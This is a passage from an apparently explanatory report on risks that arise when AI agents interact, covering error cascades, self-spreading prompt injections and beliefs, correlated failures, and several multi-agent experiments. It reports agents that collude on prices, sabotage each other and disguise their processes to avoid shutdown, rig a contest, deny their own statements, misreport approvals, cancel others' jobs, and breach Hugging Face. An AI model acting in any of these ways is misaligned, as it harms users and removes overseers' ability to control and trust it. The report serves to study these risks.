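A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that interaction risk is a separate kind of risk. On this view, a well-aligned agent acts as people would want it to after considering all the consequences. It would foresee that flooding the server hurts everyone, including its own user, and would send 10. An agent that launches a campaign behind the manager's back or approves a plan to spread misinformation is itself flawed. If developers fixed those flaws, no group problem would remain.

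But foresight alone doesn't prevent the overload. If one agent understands what is happening and sends 10 requests while the other nine send 20 each, its user gets 3.4 requests served instead of 6, and the total served rises only from 60 to 64. Restraint benefits an agent's user only if the other agents hold back too. Copies of one model might all hold back, because each could reason that the rest will probably choose as it does. Hammond and colleagues discuss this idea, which Hofstadter called "superrationality" in 1983. It fits Anthropic's observation that agents with the same model often make the same choice, but it helps little with agents from another developer.

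Agents also have **limited information**. On the server, an agent can see its own requests and a slow response, but perhaps not how many requests the others are sending. Neither driving model knew that the other had learned a different rule. A more intelligent agent might guess better, but it would still lack this information. The sceptic can fairly answer that a single agent can have this problem too. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that when people and AI know different things, even an agent helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown.

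**Differing principals** are harder for the sceptic to explain away. A principal is whoever an agent acts for, and two agents, each perfectly aligned with a different principal, may still clash. An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues describes a hypothetical case in which two countries' AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2.

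The numbers are invented, but the logic holds for any payoffs ranked in the same order. Each system would wait if the other were switched off. With both running, waiting is the better choice only if the chance that the other will act is below two-thirds. Whether waiting is better therefore depends on how far each country trusts its rival's system, and neither can create this trust just by improving its own. Baronchelli (2026) says in *Who governs the swarm?* that asking whether a single model behaves well still matters, but is "the wrong size" for a world where agents with different owners make deals.

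Finally, some agents will behave badly whatever the rest do, and if nothing punishes them, the agents that behave well are at a disadvantage. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) compare agents to a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten keep going and return with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

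The comparison isn't exact, because an agent that loses out doesn't go hungry and change its mind. The pressure would come from users who switch to more ruthless agents and developers who follow the demand, though developers could resist it. But the server example shows that bad actors can do harm even without that pressure. If nine agents send 10 requests each and a tenth sends 260, the number of requests served falls to zero. Aligning the nine better wouldn't help, but a cap on requests would solve the problem.

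Much of the objection still holds. Opus 4.5 nearly closed two of the three gaps that Shen and colleagues measured, apparently with no safeguard on the interaction. Designing single agents better might also prevent the failure in the campaign example, where the agents wait only when they expect to gain by waiting. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent that ranks obedience strictly above its task, and proves a limit on the chance of a safety violation that holds even when the agent creates other agents. Such an agent should not bypass a manager for an expected gain of 0.02.

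The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also partly fit the sceptic's view. Anderson thinks they would probably not have found the message board they shared unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, but they were not well behaved beforehand. Bariach and Law themselves call training safe agents essential, and expect that having more of them will make the whole environment safer.

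Part of this dispute is about what "separate" means. Interaction risk clearly needs separate tests, because the server agent, the campaign agents and Opus 4.1 all look much safer alone than in a group. Whether it needs separate remedies depends largely on who controls the agents. A company that runs an orchestrator and all its subagents can train them with the group in mind, and the consultancy results for Opus 4.5 suggest that better training can reduce the risk considerably. The company can't retrain agents that someone else controls, so it would need safeguards on its own agents' interactions with them.

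## How does one agent's failure spread to others?

A single broken agent is usually a small problem, because its owner can switch it off and redo the work. The problem is larger if other agents have already used what it produced, or if whatever broke it has broken them too. Errors can build up as work passes from agent to agent. One agent's failure can also start a cascade, causing other agents to fail, which then cause more failures. In a correlated failure, many agents fail together because they share a model, instructions or surroundings.

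### Errors along a chain

Suppose a job has 100 steps, and agents get each step right 99% of the time. If any mistake spoils the result and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 steps succeed is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To succeed 90% of the time, the agents would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to one agent doing all 100 steps. Handovers between agents make mistakes harder to find, because the next agent may see only a finished text, with no sign of which parts were guesses. But a group can also include reviewers. If a reviewer catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes at every step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the whole job succeeds 90% of the time.

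The news-rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues is a chain of this kind. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with jokes. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions again and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% after eight rewrites, roughly what would happen if each rewrite lost 6% of the remaining facts. Some of this loss may be harmless, since a funny version for teenagers can reasonably leave out details.

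GPT-3.5 is also a very old model. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 newer models on documents from 52 professional fields. The models were asked to make reversible edits and then undo them. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge the files again. A perfect model would return the original ledger. Each edit was done in a fresh session, so the test resembles a line of agents handing a file to each other.

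After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. The mistakes were few but severe, and the models did not flag them. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning it essentially intact. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably overstate the problem at the end of 2026.

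Compounding the loss from the first two edits overestimated the later damage. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after two edits, and at that rate it would have scored about 56% after 20, but it actually scored 71.5%. Perhaps the most fragile parts of a document are damaged first. Short tests also predicted results on long ones poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two edits but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%.

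### Outbreaks in a network

Unlike an agent in a chain, which passes its work to one other, an agent in a network may deal with many others, so one failure can cause several more. Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with R, the average number of new cases each case causes. For agents, R is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of passing the failure to each one.

If a failing agent has 5 contacts and a 10% chance of causing each one to fail, R is 0.5. The first failure causes 0.5 more on average, those cause another 0.25, and so on. The total, 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, comes to 2 agents. When R is below 1, the average outbreak is 1/(1 − R) agents.

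| Chance of passing it on, with 5 contacts | R | Average outbreak, counting the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 15% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 18% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 19% | 0.95 | 20 |
| 25% | 1.25 | Limited only by the size of the network |

Small changes have the most effect when R is near 1. Going from 10% to 11% barely changes the average size of an outbreak, but going from 18% to 19% doubles it. Once R is above 1, a failure can keep spreading through the network. At an R of 1.25, as long as there are plenty of new agents to reach, the tenth round of spreading causes about 9 new failures on average and the twentieth about 87.

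An outbreak can still die out when R is above 1, because the first few agents may by chance not pass the failure on. If R is 1.25 and each contact has an independent 25% chance of spreading the failure, the outbreak dies out about 55% of the time. A network could therefore get through several incidents unharmed and still be at risk of a very large one.

These calculations assume that every agent has the same number of contacts, but real networks often have hubs. If an orchestrator with 500 subagents fails and has a 10% chance of passing the failure to each of them, it would cause 50 more failures on average, so it deserves much more protection than a typical agent.

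### The flash crash of 2010

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is an unusually well-documented cascade among automated systems. Two US regulators investigated it: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes the joint findings that the two agencies' staff released that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of individual trades to work out what different kinds of trader did.

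At 2:32 p.m., on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. Their programs then traded rapidly with each other, which raised trading volume. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster, even as prices fell.

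By 2:45:28, the E-mini had lost 5.1% in about 13 minutes. Buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

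The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

Within half an hour, US shares had therefore recovered most of the $1 trillion they had lost. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom, including small investors with standing orders to sell if a price dropped too far, while those who bought from them got a bargain. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

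Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. Their programs took the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could react, so the price moved sooner. No program had to malfunction. R, the number of further sales each sale triggered, was above one, and the pause cut it to zero for five seconds.

Regulators began working on new rules within two weeks. On 20 May, the chair of the SEC described plans to pause trading in any single share whose price moved too far. The first pauses took effect in June 2010. They were later replaced by price bands, which block trades too far from recent prices. CME Group also wanted fixed standards for cancelling mistaken trades and an end to "stub quotes", placeholder orders that could let a valuable share sell for a penny. The SEC banned stub quotes that November.

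The crash is an imperfect guide to networks of AI agents. Trading programs follow fixed rules and react to a few numbers within milliseconds. Agents built on language models are much slower, which gives people more time to step in, but they read free text and can do anything their tools allow. The programs also traded on exchanges that could halt all trading at once, whereas it may not be clear who would operate a circuit breaker for agents on the open internet.

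The market's recovery may be the part of this comparison that applies least to networks of AI agents. Prices rebounded because buyers had a rough idea of what the shares were worth and returned once they had a moment to think. A pause doesn't make a leaked medical file private again or restore a deleted database.

But the crash does show that agents can pass on a failure without exchanging any messages. The trading programs affected each other through the price, and agents in one of Anthropic's experiments affected each other in a similar way, by flooding a job queue.

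### Ideas that pass between agents

Agents built on language models can also pass on instructions and beliefs. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed that a prompt injection can copy itself from agent to agent, like a computer virus.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread through ordinary persuasion. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to spread. Some beliefs were benign, such as a love of whales, and others were harmful, such as the view that AI should dominate humans. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if the notes it saved for later clearly promoted the belief.

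Harmful beliefs spread less readily than benign ones. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some Gemini agents that adopted it stopped working on the project and discussed "purging" colleagues who had not, though seriously harmful actions were rare. Spread also fell sharply when the first agent could reach only one other agent.

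A second experiment tested longer chains. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. The ideas now included actions, such as advertising a cryptocurrency. An agent that had added the idea to its standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so R would exceed 1 once each agent met two others. An agent that had saved it in an ordinary file passed it on 17% of the time. This difference is a good reason not to let agents rewrite their standing instructions.

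Beliefs often changed as they spread between agents. One message about American dominance turned into a remark about depending on Linux, the operating system the agents ran on. The message kept spreading, but without its harmful content.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas, added to an agent's instructions, stopped nearly all infection. The warning still worked when the researchers searched for ideas that could get past it, and some agents that had been given it persuaded infected agents to delete the idea. Agents were also harder to infect if they had work to do or knew a message came from social media. The researchers found several attempts to spread ideas on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but none that had clearly succeeded.

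Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a "real but currently limited risk". That seems right for ideas that a warned agent can recognise. But Anderson notes that the result may reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would emerge and spread in a large group of agents. Removing an idea could also be harder than preventing infection, since cleaned-up agents can catch it again from those still infected.

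A warning is less likely to help if there is nothing suspicious to notice. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used the fact that a language model can associate a number with something unrelated. One small model associated "613" with lions. They told the first of six agents to love that number and share its enthusiasm, and each agent then talked to the next. The conversations never mentioned lions, but all six agents became more likely to name the lion as their favourite animal. A filter for harmful content would find nothing in such messages, and rewording them would not reliably remove the effect.

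However, the effect faded at every step. Compared with conversations about random numbers, which also changed the agents' answers, the chosen numbers made a statistically significant difference at the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals tested. In a truthfulness test with three agents, the third agent was on average only 0.4 percentage points less accurate when the numbers were chosen to make the first agent less truthful than when they were chosen to make it more truthful.

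The association also depends on the model, so agents running a different model would probably not pick up the same bias. The version of *Thought Virus* at ICML, a machine-learning conference, replaced "Viral Misalignment" in the subtitle with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits these results better. So far, the kind of spread that is hardest to filter has also been weak.

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one agent pushed another, which was playing a human character, towards more extreme beliefs. It was more persuasive when it built on beliefs that already resonated with the character. Persuasion can also work through a whole group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found a tipping point in groups of agents that were each aligned when tested alone. If enough stubborn members argued for a harmful position, the rest adopted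 it and kept it after the stubborn ones left.

The R formula doesn't account for conformity, because it treats every contact as a separate chance for the failure to spread. When agents conform, ten colleagues who agree may be far more persuasive than ten separate conversations. Removing the agents that started the problem may not stop it, because the others keep each other convinced.

### Failures with a common cause

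Agents can fail together without any contact. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, 10 fail per day, whether or not the failures are connected.

If a company runs 1,000 agents and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, its risk depends on whether the failures are independent. If they are, between 4 and 16 agents fail on most days, and the company can plan for that. The chance of all 1,000 failing on the same day is 1 in 10^2000. But if the agents are identical and face the same conditions, there may be a 99% chance each day that none fail and a 1% chance that they all do. The company would then have roughly a 60% chance of seeing no failures in the first 50 days. Testing one agent cannot distinguish the two cases, because its failure rate is 1% in both.

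Shared causes also weaken backups. If an agent and its reviewer each fail independently 1% of the time, both fail once in 10,000 cases. If they are identical, both fail once in 100. If only half of each agent's failures come from a cause that affects both, they fail together about once in 200 cases, 50 times as often as independent agents.

Real copies of a language model fall in between. Their outputs are partly random, and each copy usually has its own task. But Hammond and colleagues point out that only a few companies can afford to train leading models, so many agents that look different may run on the same one. Even competing models learn from much of the same data, so they may share flaws.

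The common cause can also be in the agents' surroundings. Anderson gives the example of a company's shared code repository, where a single piece of text might make every agent that reads it misbehave. This is a problem for arguments that a model is safe because it has no hidden goal that it pursues everywhere, since agents with no such goal could still all go wrong in the same situation. Anderson thinks this would be less dangerous than agents secretly coordinating. How likely it is remains unknown.

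Anderson recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model from its own, ideally one from a different family. Hammond and colleagues suggest using a variety of models, introducing updates gradually and watching for agents that start to behave alike. Gradual updates help because a new flaw then reaches 10 agents before it reaches 1,000. But agents built on different models may find it harder to work together if their habits differ, like the two driving models that had learned different countries' rules for letting an ambulance through.

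## How do AI agents behave together in experiments?

Groups of agents can also develop habits that none of the agents had at the start. SIPRI's researchers cited an experiment from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) as evidence of this. Groups of 24 agents, all on the same model, played a naming game. In each turn, the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from the same ten letters. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points; if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see only its own last five turns, and its instructions never mentioned a wider group.

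The groups still settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, every agent was using the same letter within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 took about as many rounds as groups of 24.

The more worrying result is that the group came to favour one letter, although individual agents began with almost no preference. When agents on Llama 3.1 had no history and could choose only Q or M, they picked M 51% of the time. By their third turn, they picked it 56% of the time, because the model did not treat the two letters alike. After failing with M and then with Q, an agent chose M 85% of the time, but after failing with Q and then with M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated across the group, that difference pushed all the agents towards M. A tester who checked only each agent's first choice would have found no bias. Testing a single agent with invented histories could reveal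 it, but the tester would have to know which histories to try.

The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to convert everyone else. It took between 2% and 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25%, but there seems to be no typical figure for AI agents.

The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024 that chose between meaningless letters and met at random, which agents in real deployments don't do. It establishes that a group can have a preference its members don't show at first. Most of the evidence on collusion and sabotage comes from later work with stronger models.

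### Building things together

Much of that work is Anthropic's, from August 2026. In one experiment that went well, the researchers had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents searched alone, each in its own assigned section of code.

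The group running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about ten flaws per million tokens against three, but the comparison overstates the group's efficiency, because around half of its flaws lay outside the code that the separate agents had instructions to search. Inside that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's main advantage was that it looked in different places. Both searches found only 12 of the same flaws, and the agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. A group running Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

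Searching for flaws is easy to divide among agents. Anthropic also gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser, which required fitting all the agents' code together. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were accepted. Smaller groups had a larger share of their changes accepted.

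Newer models got most of their changes accepted, but all except Sonnet 5 did so mainly by avoiding each other's files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

Human programmers also divide up code for this reason, so keeping to your own files isn't obviously a failure. It only becomes a problem when a job can't be split cleanly. All of the games were bad, even when the agents cooperated smoothly. They had baffling controls and a pace that did not suit human players. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports a simpler comparison, in which two models working together on code did worse than one alone.

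### The same idea at the same time

In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name. In a writing workshop with no guidance on subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to make something impressive, over half chose one of two programming showpieces. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

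The same tendency that produces harmless duplicate story titles causes problems when agents share a scarce resource. In the queue experiment, the agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

That is about one job per 20,000 requests, which probably overstates the lost work, since many of the requests must have been repeats for the same job. It is also a single run and may have been the worst. But the cause is the same as for the ten agents that shared a server. Each agent benefits from asking more often, even though doing so hurts the group.

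In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents choose between two roads, each of which gets slower as more drivers use it. Giving all the agents the same forecast of what the others would do raised the average journey from 64 minutes to 95. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but the agents all reasoned the same way and stayed where they were. Greed can't explain this, because a purely selfish agent would have switched.

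People who got the warning took the emptier road. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The overall average was therefore 71 minutes, an apparent improvement on 95, but the agents were the ones stuck in traffic.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) comes closest to isolating the cause. Nine agents each sent a request to one of two services or waited. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, so a group could complete at most eight. With one of the models, all nine agents chose A and completed six jobs. The researchers then put a number in each agent's instructions. When all nine agents in a group saw the same number, 17 of 24 groups still sent every request to A, and the other seven groups avoided A almost entirely and completed only two to four jobs. When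 each agent saw a different number, nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs.

The total number of requests to A barely changed, at 160 of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones, but agents in the same group no longer all made the same choice. Most groups still fell short of eight, so giving each agent a different number only partly solves the problem. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would.

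### Price-fixing that nobody requested

Anthropic also had between three and eight agents sell the same product. All paid the same wholesale price, and each had the goal of maximising its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game and usually assume that buyers choose the cheapest seller.

Suppose four sellers pay 10 per item and there are 100 customers. If all four charge 15, each sells 25 items and makes a profit of 125. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all 100 customers and makes 499. The others then have to respond, and the price falls towards 10, where no seller makes a profit. The sellers are therefore better off if none of them starts cutting prices, but customers then pay more.

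When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used the public price list to match each other's prices to the penny.

The second result is weaker evidence of collusion. Fierce competition also produces identical prices, at a level close to cost, and copies of one model might choose the same price independently. But sellers can keep prices high without an agreement by watching and matching each other's prices, as German petrol stations with pricing algorithms seem to have done.

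The setup also encouraged collusion, since the agents had one goal and a private place to talk. An owner could tell an agent to obey competition law. That might well stop the explicit deals, but it would probably do less to prevent silent matching, which is often legal when people do it.

### Whom to believe

In another test, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

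A second test required more trust between agents. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the weaker candidate, but each agent also had facts of its own that should have led the group to choose the stronger one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions per model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models between 17% and 36%. Choosing at random would have been correct 50% of the time. People make the same mistake in such experiments because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

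An agent that just became more suspicious would do better on the task with the lying scout but worse on the one with the job candidates, where it has to believe a colleague who disagrees with everyone else. Mythos 5 did best on both, so it is probably better at judging sources rather than just more suspicious.

Messier examples come from the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents on various companies' models work towards shared goals for eight hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, is an outside observer's account of the project. In one game, some of the agents were secretly saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced in the group chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but by the end of the day the group no longer trusted its own records. The agent that first noticed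 the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

During a project on global poverty, a charity politely rejected the agents' tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The agents recorded this as a sign of approval, and by the end of the campaign they were telling other organisations that the charity used the tool to check over 100 million people. Kozobarich calls the Village "closer to a field site" than a controlled experiment, so these stories can't show how common such failures are. However, the group included different models, unlike those in Anthropic's tests.

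### Three agents with incompatible orders

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting instructions to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies had any information about the others. They had four hours per run, and the researchers ran the test 120 times for each model.

With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Although their instructions had not mentioned sabotage, they locked each other out of the shared machine, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down each other's work, and disguised their own programs to keep them from being shut down.

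The models differed more in how the fight ended. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a solution. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In the successful runs, the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. They removed their malicious code, left notes apologising for it and asked for a human to step in.

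This is a very good result, but it describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done. On a company's live server, the lockout before that reversal could do real damage.

A truce between agents may also not be what their users wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which version of the program performed best and let that version take over. One agent privately looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own version. The losing agents then accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions. The three users' instructions were incompatible, so they could not all be followed. A slightly rigged contest is much better than sabotage, but the losing users might have wanted to be consulted first.

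The researchers built the conflict into the task and gave each agent enough control over the machine to exclude the others. They based the scenario on behaviour from real deployments, so it isn't far-fetched. But the results are evidence of what agents do once they have such orders, not of how often anyone will give them.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

Most people who share a budget or a calendar have requests that compete a little, but a sensible compromise usually exists. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied 77 such scenarios with five models. They compared one agent serving every user, which they call a coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent.

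In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the work the agents finished, as a share of the best possible result.

| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can message each other | Separate agents that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

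Messages helped a lot here, but teams that used them still achieved less than half of what a single agent did. Many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents in total.

Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so training agents on the group's score alone could teach them to interfere with each other.

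In a second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, each acting for one patient. Opus 5 teams succeeded less often with direct messages (69.5%) than without them (81%), though both could read shared patient notes. The harder scenarios spread the facts about a patient over several calls. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed such a patient, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was usually not the problem.

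Timing mattered more in a third setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user always had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met this request about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, another agent had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the ordering agent had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. The software delivered messages between steps, so an agent could check out before reading them. This is at least partly a software fault, which a smarter model would not necessarily fix.

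In a fourth setting, four programmers' agents had to get bug fixes into a shared release. Teams of agents delivered about 80% of the possible value, compared with just over 90% for a single agent.

A single agent that sees everyone's requests is a demanding standard for comparison. Colleagues might accept one, but rival companies or a buyer and a seller probably would not, so for them the results measure how much performance they lose by using separate agents, which they can't avoid. Language models helped to write the scenarios, and a Claude model judged whether agents had permission to interfere, but its judgements weren't checked against human ones. The main scores are more reliable because Paliskara and colleagues calculated them directly from the logs. They also found that clearer instructions or small changes to the software could close much of the gap, which suggests that the agents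 had abilities they weren't using.

### Agents left running for days

These experiments all have a fixed task and a score. In a less structured study, *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a group chat and control of their own virtual machines, then invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break the agents. Four agents ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

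Most of the resulting security failures involved one agent and one person, such as an agent that gave 124 email records to a stranger. A few depended on contact between agents. One researcher told two agents to keep responding to each other, and they did so for at least nine days, during which they started to design a protocol for coordinating with each other. Their exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, while the search for software flaws used 450 times as many.

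Another researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a rulebook that the researcher could secretly edit. The agent then removed people from the chat and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the rulebook with another agent without prompting, which gave the researcher a possible way to attack that agent too.

Contact between agents helped too. One agent refused a suspicious request and warned a second agent that had complied with it. The two then agreed to be more careful. When someone claimed that their owner's account had been stolen, both agents rightly suspected a trick. But they checked by asking that same account, and each took the other's agreement as confirmation.

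Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures are possible and did not estimate how often they happen. People started most of the agents' actions, and the software was new and buggy. It can also be hard to tell which actions agents take on their own. Before the deliberate loop, an owner panicked over what looked like an endless conversation and took one of the agents down. It turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

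Emergence AI let agents run for 15 days in a simulated town. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town with the same roles and rules. Four copies each used a single model, and the fifth mixed them. Agents could propose laws and vote on them, and had to gather resources to keep going. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), all ten agents in the Grok 4.1 Fast town were gone within four days, amid extreme violence. The GPT-5-mini town also lost all ten, but with little violence. The Gemini 3 Flash town was violent but lost no agents. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 town governed itself peacefully. In the mixed town, three agents remained.

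Each town ran only once, so luck may explain some of the differences, and the results don't reliably rank the models. The designers also let agents punch, steal and start fires, options that few office tools give them. The more useful finding is that agents running the same model behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town where every agent ran that model. If that holds up, a developer that tests its agents only with copies of themselves may not learn how they will behave around agents running other models. Nearly all the experiments here have this limitation.

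### Do better models cooperate better?

Newer Claude models mostly behave better in groups than older ones. Mythos 5 was the best at spotting a liar and pooling evidence, and its agents nearly always made peace. Newer models also merged more of their code. Shen and colleagues measured an ethics gap between single agents and organisations of agents, and on most tasks it was smaller for Opus 4.5 than for Opus 4.1.

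However, newer models are usually both more capable and trained differently, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of capability and training. Sonnet 5 was better at sharing code than Mythos Preview, which hints that training matters at least as much as capability.

The clinic results also support Anthropic's view that smarter models don't automatically coordinate better. The table shows the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while rebooking anyone they displaced. It covers the scenarios in which the facts about each patient arrived over several calls.

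| Model | One agent for all patients | One agent per patient | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 76.3% | 67.9% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70.2% | 44.9% | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.6% | 44.8% | 14.8 |

The model that did best alone lost the most when the job was divided among many agents. When patients gave all the facts in one call, the gap between one agent and a team shrank to 4 points for GPT-5.6-sol, while Opus 5's was about 12. A high score for one agent is therefore a poor guide to how well a team will do, and the size of the gap depends a lot on how the task distributes information. Stronger models released since may well do better, but Opus 5 was already strong, and its teams still got less than half as much done as one agent in the computing-budget test.

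More capable agents are also better at winning fights. Runs with the older Claude models often continued for a long time without a result, partly because no agent could keep an advantage for long. Anthropic found that Mythos agents often locked the others out before looking for a peaceful solution. Most of their conflicts ended within two hours. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

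Better models may therefore produce bad outcomes less often without making each one milder. If Mythos 5's results carried over to a company with 1,000 such clashes a year, about 20 would end without a truce, and an unknown number of the others would include a lockout before the truce. That is far better than the older models' record. But a person who might have stepped in during a four-hour stalemate could easily miss a lockout that takes a few minutes.

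## What have real incidents shown?

In July 2026, people missed a much larger incident than a lockout. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to check whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

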